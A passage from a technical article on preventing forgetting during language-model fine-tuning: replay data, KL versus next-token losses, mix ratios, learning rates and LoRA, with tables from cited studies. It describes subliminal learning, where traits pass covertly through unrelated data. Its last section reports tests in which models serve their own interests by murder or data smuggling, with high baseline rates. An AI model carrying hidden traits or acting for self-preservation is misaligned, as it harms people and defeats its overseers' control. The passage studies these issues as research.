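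Raising $\beta$ instead greatly reduced reward and never fully restored the two reading scores. With a suitable $\gamma$, the scores recovered with little loss of reward. The penalty with $\beta$ applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly constrain how the model handles reading comprehension passages. Even with pretraining text mixed in, the final model still trailed GPT-3 on both reading tests and on translation.

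In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed the target examples instead. They showed Llama-2-7b-chat each question with its reference answer, had it write its own version of the answer, and trained it on that version. For mathematics, they kept the rewritten answer only if it reached the same result as the reference.

After ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset about calling software functions, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 29.4% to 21.5%, but with rewritten answers it was 29.1%. GPT-4 preferred the original model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time. This fell to 23% after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, but was 67% with rewritten answers. Rewriting preserved safety less well, as the share of jailbreak attempts the model resisted fell from 89% to 55%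 after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers and to 66% with the rewritten ones.

The later experiments with news stories and with GPT-4.1's rewrites gave mixed results for rewriting. Rewriting also can't remove what is new in the target examples, so there is still a reason to add positive examples.

### The combined loss

In supervised fine-tuning, adding positive examples means adding a second term to the loss:

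$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{target}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{replay}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the usual loss on the target examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much the positive examples count. $L_{\mathrm{replay}}$ comes in two forms. The first, the next-token loss, is the ordinary SFT loss computed on the positive examples. The second compares the model in training with the original model, $\pi_0$, at every position in a positive example with input $x$ and response $y$:

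$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

If the original model wrote the response, the two forms push the weights in the same direction on average. To see why, take one position, and let $p$ be the original model's probabilities there and $q$ those of the model in training. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = -\sum_v p(v)\log q(v) + \sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

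The first sum is the average next-token loss when the token is sampled from $p$, the original model's distribution. The second sum doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The same holds at every position, and therefore for the whole response.

This argument requires plain samples from the original model. If a developer discards some responses or samples at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, the text no longer follows $\pi_0$ and the two losses have different targets.

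Even with plain samples, the next-token loss is noisier than the KL loss. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the KL loss with respect to the score of token $v$ is $q(v) - p(v)$. The gradient of the next-token loss is $q(v) - 1$ if $v$ is the token in the text and $q(v)$ otherwise.

In the earlier example of the half-written reply about ice, the original model gives 50% to ending the sentence and 50% to "because". At the start of training $q$ equals $p$, so the KL gradient is exactly zero, as it should be for a model that hasn't forgotten anything. The next-token gradient for "end" is −0.5 if the sampled reply stops there and +0.5 if it continues. These cancel over many samples, but sampling noise in each small batch still moves the weights needlessly.

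*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) addresses the closely related problem of estimating a divergence from samples. It proves that using the full distribution at each position never gives a noisier estimate than using only the sampled tokens, and reports that the corresponding gradient made training more stable.

The KL loss needs more computing resources because the program also has to run the original model on each positive example during training, or store its probabilities in advance. LoRA reduces the memory needed because it keeps the original weights separate from the added ones, so the program doesn't need a second copy of the model.

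### When other people wrote the text

The two losses differ much more when the positive examples come from somewhere other than the original model. The next-token loss then trains the model to imitate whoever wrote the text. The KL loss still trains it to match the original model, because it uses the text only as context for comparing the two models' predictions.

Marek and colleagues saw the difference when they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language that the model had probably seen little of. They measured forgetting with MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Meta hasn't published Llama's training data, so they tried replacing it with public training data from a different model, OLMo 3, and with text that Llama generated itself.

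With the KL loss, either kind of text prevented almost all the forgetting. With the next-token loss, the OLMo data caused more forgetting than using no positive examples, probably because the model was learning two unfamiliar kinds of text instead of one.

Instruction-trained models learn to write replies but usually not users' messages, so they may be poor at inventing questions to answer. To get suitable text from Llama, Marek's group gave it only the special token that marks the start of a text. This matches the format of pretraining, so the model writes a document. The first three samples began as a paper on a randomised trial, an article about the history of Cinderella and a Python program.

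Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, couldn't generate text varied enough to make a meaningful difference, so they used web pages from a public collection, OpenWebText, instead. They used LoRA to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of each of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline.

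They trained on the web pages with the next-token loss and added a separate KL penalty on the target examples. In the table, "forgetting" is the average drop, in points, across six general tests, and "learning" is the average gain on the writing tasks, measured in points of similarity to a reference answer.

| Web pages per target example | Weight of KL penalty | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
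| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The strongest KL penalty eliminated forgetting mainly by stopping the models from learning much. Web pages alone removed about two-thirds of the forgetting and hardly affected learning. The models scored around 81 on the writing tasks before training, so none of these runs taught them much, and a larger change in behaviour might be harder to make with so little forgetting.

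The result for web pages alone appears to contradict the Verilog experiment, where next-token training on substitute text did harm. The length of training may explain the difference. Riemer's models were trained on about 1,000 web pages per task, probably too few to teach a new style, while the Verilog run was far larger. The tests also differed. Riemer's included IFEval and a coding test, where ordinary fine-tuning can do a lot of damage, so there was more forgetting to prevent. Until someone varies these factors separately, the KL loss is the safer choice for text that the original model didn't write.

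### Answers to ordinary instructions

All three tests in the Verilog experiment were multiple-choice, and such tests can miss the worst damage. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers about recent biomedical articles or engineering documents. The answers averaged about 30 tokens. After training, MMLU scores, which they computed from the probabilities of the answer options, fell by only 0.4 points on average, while IFEval scores fell by 45 points and MATH-500 scores by 28.

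The models had learned to be brief. Their typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, and their typical MATH-500 solution from 242 to 42. When asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, all in lowercase, one model replied, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." Training on a dataset of one-line corrections could also make a model's responses too short.

Shi's group then compared several kinds of positive examples. For their own method, the original model answered 9,600 prompts covering instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. The table shows the average loss on five general tests, across three models and two subjects.

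| Positive examples | Replay loss | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 |
| The target answers themselves | KL | 20.6 |
| Text the model wrote from a start token | KL | 9.2 |
| The model's own answers to instructions | KL | 2.4 |
| The model's own answers to instructions | Next-token | 3.1 |
| The dataset's answers to the same instructions | Next-token | 7.5 |

With their own answers and the KL loss, the models learned about as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of text mattered much more than the choice of loss, at least when the original model wrote the text. IFEval scores still fell 14 points with text generated from a start token, compared with about 3 points with answers to instructions. A KL penalty constrains the model most on the kind of text it is applied to, and text generated from a start token resembles web pages more than answers to users.

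The comparison somewhat favours the winning method. Its five prompt categories match the abilities that the tests measure, whereas a model given only a start token produces whatever text it happens to. Shi's group also tuned $\lambda$ and the training schedule for their own method and reused those settings for the alternatives. But the gap is large, and developers can also choose prompts that match the abilities they care about.

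The prompts can't cover every task, so it matters whether protection spreads to tasks that aren't among the positive examples. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, gave a model short descriptions of four tasks and had it write the questions and answers. They mixed these examples into training on a new task, classifying opinions in Chinese text, and tested Qwen3-4B on four other tasks.

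Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the four omitted tasks by 4.3 points. Positive examples from a single task hardly helped, and accuracy still fell by 4.0 points. With examples from all four described tasks, accuracy rose by 1.1 points, about the same as with stored real examples, and the model learned the new task equally well. Variety therefore seems to matter as well as quantity. But the omitted tasks closely resembled the included ones. For example, one was a set of arithmetic word problems, and the positive examples already included GSM8K. The result doesn't show that practice in arithmetic and common sense would preserve a model's French or keep it following an unusual system prompt.

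Cho's group also told the model about the new task and let it choose which two of the four tasks to practise. When the 4-billion-parameter model chose, 95.7% of its previously correct answers on the omitted tasks stayed correct, compared with 92.9% when the tasks were chosen at random. Two smaller models did no better than random choice.

### Stored questions with fresh answers

A developer who still has the old training data can keep its questions and replace its answers with the current model's own. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight tasks one after another, using the ordinary next-token loss. After each task, they had the latest model answer questions from the earlier tasks, scored the answers with a program, and added the best ones to the training data for the next task.

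The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Forgetting" is the average drop in a task's score between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence. The percentages are the number of old examples relative to new ones.

| Old examples mixed in | Forgetting | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 55.0 |
| 1%, stored answers | 4.3 | 62.6 |
| 1%, the model's best answers | 2.3 | 65.5 |
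| 10%, stored answers | 1.4 | 66.1 |
| 10%, the model's best answers | 0.7 | 65.9 |

Fresh answers clearly helped when there were few old examples. At 10%, they still reduced forgetting but did not raise the final score. Stored answers are therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who has plenty of them, unless they have gone stale in the way Irpan and colleagues describe.

Large projects can combine several sources. Drayson (2026), in the *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes how the company Locai Labs adapted Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, to use a computer terminal, speak Welsh and know British customs. NVIDIA had published the model's training data, so Locai could use both stored and generated examples:

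| Part of the mixture | Examples | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal sessions | 30,000 | 595.9 |
| Welsh conversations | 20,000 | 35.9 |
| Welsh parliamentary and legal translations | 37,500 | 9.8 |
| British customs | 1,410 | 1.4 |
| The model's new identity | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Positive: NVIDIA's original instruction data | 15,000 | 52.0 |
| Positive: Nemotron's answers to chat prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 |
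| Positive: Nemotron's long reasoning | 2,060 | 3.3 |

The positive examples make up 22% of the mixture's examples but only about 10% of its tokens, because the terminal sessions are so long. The identity examples train the model to internalise a system prompt. To make them, Locai had Nemotron answer questions about itself under a prompt describing Jupiter-N, then deleted the prompt.

Jupiter-N improved on its targets, and its score on a terminal test rose from 43.6% to 52.7%. Its GSM8K score barely changed (93.6% before, 94.0% after), and its IFEval score stayed at 90.2% with reasoning switched on. Locai didn't report a large run without positive examples, so these figures don't show how much the examples contributed.

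Results from trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron were less favorable. Without generated positive examples, IFEval fell from 88.7% to 86.1% and GSM8K from 85.8% to 81.7%. With them, IFEval fell only to 88.2%, but GSM8K fell to 81.1%. Locai changed other settings between those runs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples either. The remaining gap in IFEval was one reason Locai added NVIDIA's original data to the large run.

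### When positive examples contain the behaviour to remove

Positive examples preserve whatever the original model does, including the behaviour that the developer is trying to change. For example, a developer might fine-tune for the effect of the prompt "Answer in one short sentence". The original model answers "Why does ice float?" with a paragraph. If that paragraph is used as a positive example and a one-sentence answer as a target example, the model is trained on two conflicting answers to the same question.

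The combined loss settles the conflict by compromise. Suppose the target data gives the next token probabilities $p_{\mathrm{target}}$, the original model gives $p_0$, and the same input appears equally often in both sets. The loss is then lowest at

$$q = \frac{p_{\mathrm{target}} + \lambda\, p_0}{1 + \lambda}$$

In the ice example, the prompted model ends the sentence 90% of the time and the original model 50%. The trained model would end it 70% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 82% with $\lambda = 0.25$. Adding more positive examples of this kind would undo the training.

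The positive examples should therefore come from inputs where the developer wants no change. When training a model to be brief, these could be hard mathematics problems, requests for code and questions that ask for a detailed explanation. The model must still learn to tell questions that call for one sentence from those that don't, so borderline examples are especially useful.

The conflict is easier to miss when a developer is overwriting "Agree with whatever answer the user proposes". Even without that prompt, the original model sometimes accepts a user's mistake. A developer can either leave out inputs that invite this behaviour, such as messages in which the user proposes a wrong answer, or keep the inputs and discard the bad answers.

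Discarding bad answers doesn't stop the KL loss from teaching the behavior they show. Suppose the original model begins its reply to a wrong guess with "You're right" a third of the time and "It's" the rest of the time, and the developer keeps only the replies that begin with "It's". The next-token loss teaches the model to begin with "It's" every time. But the KL loss compares the trained model's probabilities with the original model's at each position, and at the first position the original model still gives "You're" a probability of one third. The KL loss therefore teaches the model to keep agreeing a third of the time, although every saved reply is a correction. For such inputs, a developer should use the next-token loss on the filtered replies or leave the inputs out.

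The model's own answers also need to be filtered well to be good positive examples. When Chen and Zhu's group replaced the highest-scoring answers with the lowest-scoring ones from the same model, forgetting at the 10% level rose from 0.7 to 3.5 points, which was worse than with stored answers.

They also tried a filter that needs no correct answers and keeps the replies to which the model itself gave the highest probability. It worked nearly as well on average, but did poorly on one set of arithmetic problems, where the model was often confidently wrong. It would be a bad choice for removing sycophancy, because a sycophantic model may well be confident when it agrees. A developer can compare replies to arithmetic problems with known answers, but there are no such answers for flattery, so the developer has to rely on people or another model to judge it.

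Reasoning needs checking as well as the final reply. When Locai generated its examples about British customs, it used a model that doesn't reason before replying, because the reasoning would have revealed the background information in the system prompt. Similarly, a model that reasons under the agreement prompt might write "I was told to agree" and then give a reply that looks harmless.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

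A filter can remove only what it can recognise, and models can pass on traits through text that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Give a model a system prompt such as "You love cats" and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
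2. Discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists, without that system prompt.
4. Ask the trained model for its favourite animal.

After training, the model sometimes names cats much more often than before. The training uses the basic method for internalising a system prompt, but on inputs where the prompt should make no difference. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that strict filtering removed 23–38% of the number data in the original experiments, and the trained model still picked up the trait.

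The effect also occurs with data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new fine-tuning tasks, along with a method that detected and prevented the transfer without harming performance on the task. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), models picked up a preference from faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. One model's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 points when the text contradicted the preference, so checking what the text means would not have caught the transfer in either case.

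But Nief's group found that the effect is fragile. It was strongest at middling LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The original Qwen2.5-7B named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher with LoRA at rank 32, it did so 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Full fine-tuning may not always prevent the effect, since it also appears in GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method.

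Positive examples largely fit the conditions for transfer. The same model writes the text and trains on it, many developers use LoRA, and a developer may use one default system prompt in both training and deployment. So the original model's answers about chemistry or French grammar could in principle help preserve its sycophancy, even if no user makes a mistake in them. However, the subliminal experiments all measured how well a model picks up a new trait, not whether an old one survives training against it. They also used teachers that had been given a strong preference. An ordinary model's mild tendency to agree would probably have a weaker effect, and the target examples train the model directly against it.

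The risk is greater if a developer samples positive examples with the unwanted prompt still in place. Some positive examples for overwriting, such as those where the user is right, include that prompt. If the model generates those replies with the agreement line in its context, the developer has repeated the first step of the subliminal procedure. The developer can avoid this by deleting the line before sampling and restoring it in the training input.

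Methods such as on-policy replay, in which each version of a model writes examples for the next, could also carry a trait forward. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones. A developer who generates all the positive examples from one well-tested original model needs to check only that model.

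## How much to mix in, when, and at what learning rate

A developer can control the strength of replay through the weight $\lambda$ on the replay loss or through the share of positive examples in the training data. If a share $p$ of the data is positive, the average loss is

$$(1-p)\,L_{\mathrm{target}} + p\,L_{\mathrm{replay}}$$

Dividing the mixed loss $(1-p)L_{\mathrm{target}} + pL_{\mathrm{replay}}$ by $1-p$ gives $L_{\mathrm{target}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{replay}}$, with $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. A mix with 1% replay data therefore has a $\lambda$ of about 0.01, an even mix has a $\lambda$ of 1, and a mix with 91% replay data has a $\lambda$ of about 10.

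### Is 1% enough?

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments to measure the effect of the mix. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 kinds of text, such as emails, computer code and mathematics exercises, with between 0 and 5% pretraining data mixed in. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text, and found that one formula predicts it well:

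$$L_{\mathrm{after}} = L_{\mathrm{before}} + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and $N$ is the number of parameters. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each kind of text.

For the mathematics exercises, $\alpha$ is 0.74 and $B$ is about 9,100, so making 1% of the mix pretraining data divides the middle term by $(1+91)^{0.74} \approx 28$. For English Wikipedia, which is much closer to the pretraining text, $\alpha$ is 0.53 and $B$ is 287, and the same 1% only halves the term. Replay thus helped most with the unfamiliar text, which also caused the most forgetting.

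Mixing in pretraining data hardly affected how well the models learned the target text. When target text was scarce, a little pretraining data helped by reducing overfitting. The models also needed very little of it; one run with 1% pretraining data had seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens when it reached its best result. In long runs with a much smaller pool of pretraining data, however, the smallest model saw the same passages so often that it overfitted to them and forgot more.

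The 1% figure comes from models that only continue text, and a fine-tuned model can stop following instructions while still predicting web pages well. Instruction following seems to need more replay. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents to answer questions about them. For replay, it used Qwen3-8B's own answers to prompts from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset.

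| Training | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat answers | 36 | 79 |
| The same mix, then distillation from the original model | 41 | 83 |

Mixing in 30% chat answers reduced the drop in IFEval score from 40 points to 6, but it also lowered the knowledge score by 7 points. No mix kept the original IFEval score, not even one made up entirely of chat answers.

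The researchers studied that last result by sampling answers from Qwen3-32B and training the same model on them. Its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. They suggest sampling noise is the cause. Once a noisy batch has moved the weights, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that produced the data, and errors can build up.

The constant $E$ in Bethune's formula reflects a similar degradation. It is about 0.05 for almost every kind of text, and some degradation remains even if all the fine-tuning data is pretraining data. Pretraining ends with a very low learning rate, which lets the model settle, and fine-tuning at a higher rate partly undoes this. Lowering the learning rate can reduce the degradation, but adding positive examples can't remove it.

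The on-policy replay experiments by Chen and Zhu's group fall between these two studies. Mixing in 1% as many old examples as new ones cut forgetting by about two-thirds, and mixing in 10% cut it by nine-tenths. A developer who cares about instruction following could reasonably start at 10–30% and adjust after testing.

### Counting tokens as well as examples

A percentage can also refer to either the share of examples or the share of tokens. Suppose a developer has 10,000 target examples of 200 tokens each and 10,000 positive examples of 2,000 tokens each. The target examples contain 2 million tokens and the positive ones 20 million, so the mix is 50% positive by example and 91% positive by token.

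How the training program averages the loss determines which figure matters. If it averages within each example first, the positive and target examples count equally. If it averages over all the tokens in a batch, the positive examples get ten times the weight of the target examples, so a developer who wanted $\lambda = 1$ has trained with $\lambda = 10$.

Training for brevity makes the imbalance worse. If each target reply is one 12-token sentence, 10,000 replies contain only 120,000 tokens, and the same positive examples make up more than 99% of the total. The imbalance can also be in the opposite direction, as it was with Jupiter-N's long terminal sessions.

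The token share somewhat overstates how much positive examples that the model wrote itself affect training. The model already gives most of those tokens a high probability, so they change the weights little, while a surprising token in a target example changes them a lot. Still, a developer should know both the token share and the example share before comparing a mix with a published one. The two shares are the same for the 1% from Bethune's group, which cut all text into sequences of 1,024 tokens.

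Using only 1,000 of the long positive examples would correct the imbalance by equalising the token counts, but would also lose variety. Lowering the weight on the replay loss, or averaging the loss within each example, would correct it while keeping all the long examples.

### When the model has no room

Choosing $\lambda$ well can't help if no setting of the weights satisfies both kinds of example. Take a model with a single weight $w$, which starts at 1, and an output of $w \cdot x$. The developer wants the output for input 2 to become 0 and the output for input 1 to stay at 1. With squared errors, the combined loss is

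$$(2w)^2 + \lambda (w-1)^2$$

Setting the derivative $8w + 2\lambda(w-1)$ to zero gives $w = \lambda/(4+\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Final weight | Output for 2 (should be 0) | Output for 1 (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 0.71 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the model learns most of the new behaviour but loses most of the old. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 preserves most of the old behaviour, but the output for input 2 then falls only from 2 to 1.43. Adding more positive examples would shift the balance between old and new behaviour without improving the trade-off.

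A second weight solves the problem. Suppose the model also receives a signal that is 1 when a system prompt is present and 0 otherwise, and multiplies it by a weight $v$. If the prompt accompanies only the input 2, then $w = 1$ and $v = -2$ give both desired outputs.

Marek and colleagues looked for the same limit in small language models. Earlier research suggests that a language model can store about 2–4 bits per parameter, or 1.5–3 megabytes for their 6-million-parameter model. They trained one copy on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on text the models had generated themselves.

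The lightly trained copy improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained copy started out better at English but could improve at Spanish only by losing some of its English ability, and the weight on the penalty determined how much it lost. In related runs, small or heavily trained models with a strong penalty failed to reach a target level of Spanish within 100 passes through the data. Larger models did better, although replay reduced forgetting more than size did.

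Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so this limit could matter in practice. But a model usually has much less to learn from a system prompt than from a language. For example, "Answer in one short sentence" contains almost no new information, and the model can already do it when asked. Running out of capacity is probably a greater danger when a developer also wants to teach the model a long document.

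Heavy pretraining may also make a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, which is another reason to keep the changes small. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that, at a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning damages a model more the longer it was pretrained. Adding random noise to the weights has a similar effect, and a lack of room can't explain that damage because noise contains nothing to learn.

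### Lower learning rates

In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on about 10,000 medical calculations with worked solutions, once at a learning rate of 1e-6 and once at 5e-6. "General" in the table is the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | Medical, low rate | General, low rate | Medical, high rate | General, high rate |
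|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | All weights | 49.5 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | All weights | 54.8 | 78.4 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | All weights | 55.9 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | 12.6 | 58.3 | 17.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | LoRA | 19.5 | 76.4 | 23.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | LoRA | 22.3 | 12.4 | 38.6 | 12.4 |

In full fine-tuning, the Qwen models scored 3–5 points higher on the medical test with the higher learning rate than with the lower one, but 24–29 points lower on the general tests. Gemma scored 41 points lower on the general tests and no higher on the medical test.

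Lin's group also derived an upper limit on forgetting. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task and steps of size $\eta$, forgetting is at most

$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \eta$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps reduce only the second term. This fits their finding that a low rate prevents much of the damage but not always all of it.

Short answers seemed to make high learning rates safer. On a product-classification task, the higher rate did little harm when the training answers contained only a label, but much more when they included reasoning. The researchers attribute this to labels containing fewer surprising tokens. But short answers don't guarantee that brevity training is safe, because those in Shi's experiment severely damaged instruction following.

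Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that earlier comparisons used settings that exaggerated how much SFT forgets. They repeated the most extreme case from Chen's comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning, in which Llama-3.1-8B learned MMLU questions and lost 38.5 points on other tasks. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model improved more on MMLU, matching reinforcement learning, and lost essentially nothing on the other tasks. On a tool-use task, the gentler settings gained 1 point less on the new skill but kept 9 points more of general ability.

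This weakens the case that a model has to learn from its own fresh samples to avoid forgetting. But when Joshi's group carefully tuned both SFT and on-policy distillation from a teacher that could see a correct solution, the on-policy method kept some advantage. With general ability allowed to fall by at most 3 points, SFT gained 7 points on bar exam questions and the on-policy method gained 18.5. The two methods were about equal on chemistry questions and tool use under the same limit.

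A developer who chooses the learning rate by looking only at the target task can easily pick a harmful one. On the chemistry questions, choosing SFT settings that way added 2 points of skill and 7 points of forgetting. Joshi and colleagues also tracked the training loss and the size of the weight changes, but neither gave warning of severe forgetting. They propose a short search that does test general ability:

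1. Start with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range.
2. If general ability falls by more than 2 points, try a lower rate. Otherwise try a higher one. Keep halving the range until no rates are left to try.
3. Of the settings tried, take the one with the best sum of new skill and general ability, and check whether a larger batch improves it.

In a retrospective test on existing results, this procedure needed four training runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for two of the three tasks and came within 3 points of the best result on the third.

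A low learning rate can limit how much the model learns, though. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on the Galician language. A low rate reduced the average drop in scores on four general tests from 14.3 points to 0.7, but the fine-tuned model's Galician beat the original model's in 77.5% of comparisons, compared with 89% at the ordinary rate.

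A lower learning rate doesn't always preserve more general ability. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that one pass of training on reasoning examples cut Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher of two rates and to 40.5% at the lower one. The model also learned less at the lower rate, scoring 28.7% on AIME 2024 instead of 44.3%. It may have got worse at following instructions before it had properly learned the new way of reasoning. However, a second pass at the lower rate raised its AIME score to 39% and left IFEval at 41.6%, so incomplete training is at best part of the explanation.

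### Replay and higher rates

A low learning rate also slows training. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models to the same level of Spanish at many learning rates. Once the rate was low, halving it again doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. With replay, the models reached that level much sooner at a high rate, without the forgetting that a high rate otherwise caused.

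This doesn't contradict the other studies, because Lin's and Joshi's groups used no replay. Speed matters most for large datasets, where training for ten times as many steps is a serious expense. A dataset for one system prompt might contain only 10,000 short replies, so a developer can usually afford to combine replay with a fairly low rate. Marek's speed test also used very small models, so it is less certain that a large model would tolerate a high rate as well.

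### Does LoRA forget less?

Biderman and colleagues titled their 2024 paper *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Marek's group also found that LoRA learned less, but they found that it forgot more.

The test by Marek's group may have been unfair to LoRA. It used one model of 205 million parameters and the same low learning rate for every method, but LoRA often needs a higher rate than training all the weights. De la Fuente and Conmy, for example, used a rate ten times as high for LoRA. Marek's group also trained each model until it stopped improving on new text, so slower learning meant more steps in which the model could forget.

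In the medical experiment, the two Qwen models kept more general ability with LoRA at the higher rate, but they learned so little that this is a weak reason to use it. Qwen3-4B scored 23.7% on the medical test with LoRA. When Lin's group trained all its weights at the low rate, it scored 54.8%, and its general score was also slightly higher. Gemma's general score under LoRA was 12.4% at both rates. Because the score was so low and didn't change with the rate, the cause may be incorrectly formatted answers rather than ordinary forgetting.

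The Galician experiment is more informative because LoRA learned about as much there as ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA lost 2 points on MMLU, compared with 10 for ordinary fine-tuning, and gained 5 on a test of common-sense reasoning. But it lost 46 points on IFEval, while ordinary fine-tuning lost 25. Anyone who tested the two models only on MMLU would have concluded that LoRA forgets less. When Thinking Machines tried LoRA on the company documents, it learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and still lost instruction-following ability.

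LoRA is a good way to save memory during training, but not a dependable way to prevent forgetting. The choice of test, the learning rate and the amount learned can each change whether LoRA or full fine-tuning causes less forgetting.

### Replay during training or afterwards

De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether damage from fine-tuning can be repaired by training on positive examples afterward. They used Qwen3-32B, which had lost over 20 points on GPQA Diamond after learning a philosophy from Claude Opus's responses.

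The philosophy centres on impermanence. Li and colleagues used it in their 2026 paper *Model-Spec Midtraining*, with a written specification and a set of responses in which Claude Opus reasons from that point of view. A model that has learned this philosophy should be less likely to protect itself, so the target behaviour is tested with invented scenarios in which the model can serve its own interests by committing murder or smuggling out data. A lower rate of these actions means the model has learned the philosophy better.

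To create the replay data, de la Fuente and Conmy had Qwen3-32B answer 2,956 generic instructions, with its own long reasoning. They shuffled these answers in with 9,963 of Opus's responses, so replay made up 23% of the examples. In the table, "Misbehaviour" is the average rate across the two kinds of scenario, and all figures are percentages.

| Training data | GPQA Diamond | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
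| None (original model) | 70 | 40–46 |
| Opus's responses | 48.0 | 2–3 |
| Philosophical responses that Qwen wrote itself | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Opus's responses mixed with Qwen's generic answers | 68.7 | 4.0 |
| Opus's responses, then Qwen's generic answers | 71.2 | 41.0 |
| Opus's responses mixed with Claude Sonnet's generic answers | 38.9 | 1.0 |

Replay from the start preserved almost all of the GPQA score and the target behaviour, with a murder rate averaging 5.4% across three training runs. Replay afterwards restored the GPQA score just as well, but the model went back to misbehaving about as often as the original. The paper gives two figures for its murder rate, 48% and 35%, both far above 5.4%. The late-replay result comes from a separate earlier run, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

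Training on Sonnet's answers to the same instructions didn't protect the GPQA score at all. The model gave a usable final answer to only about half the questions, compared with 99% in a matching run with Qwen's answers. Training on generic instructions is therefore not enough unless the answers come from a suitable source, which also mattered in the other experiments with off-model data. De la Fuente and Conmy ran this comparison once and only with Sonnet, so another model's answers might do better.

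The row in which Qwen wrote the philosophical responses itself is closest to the basic recipe for internalising a prompt. That model did worse on both measures than the one trained on Opus's responses with replay, so having a model write its own target examples doesn't remove the need for replay.

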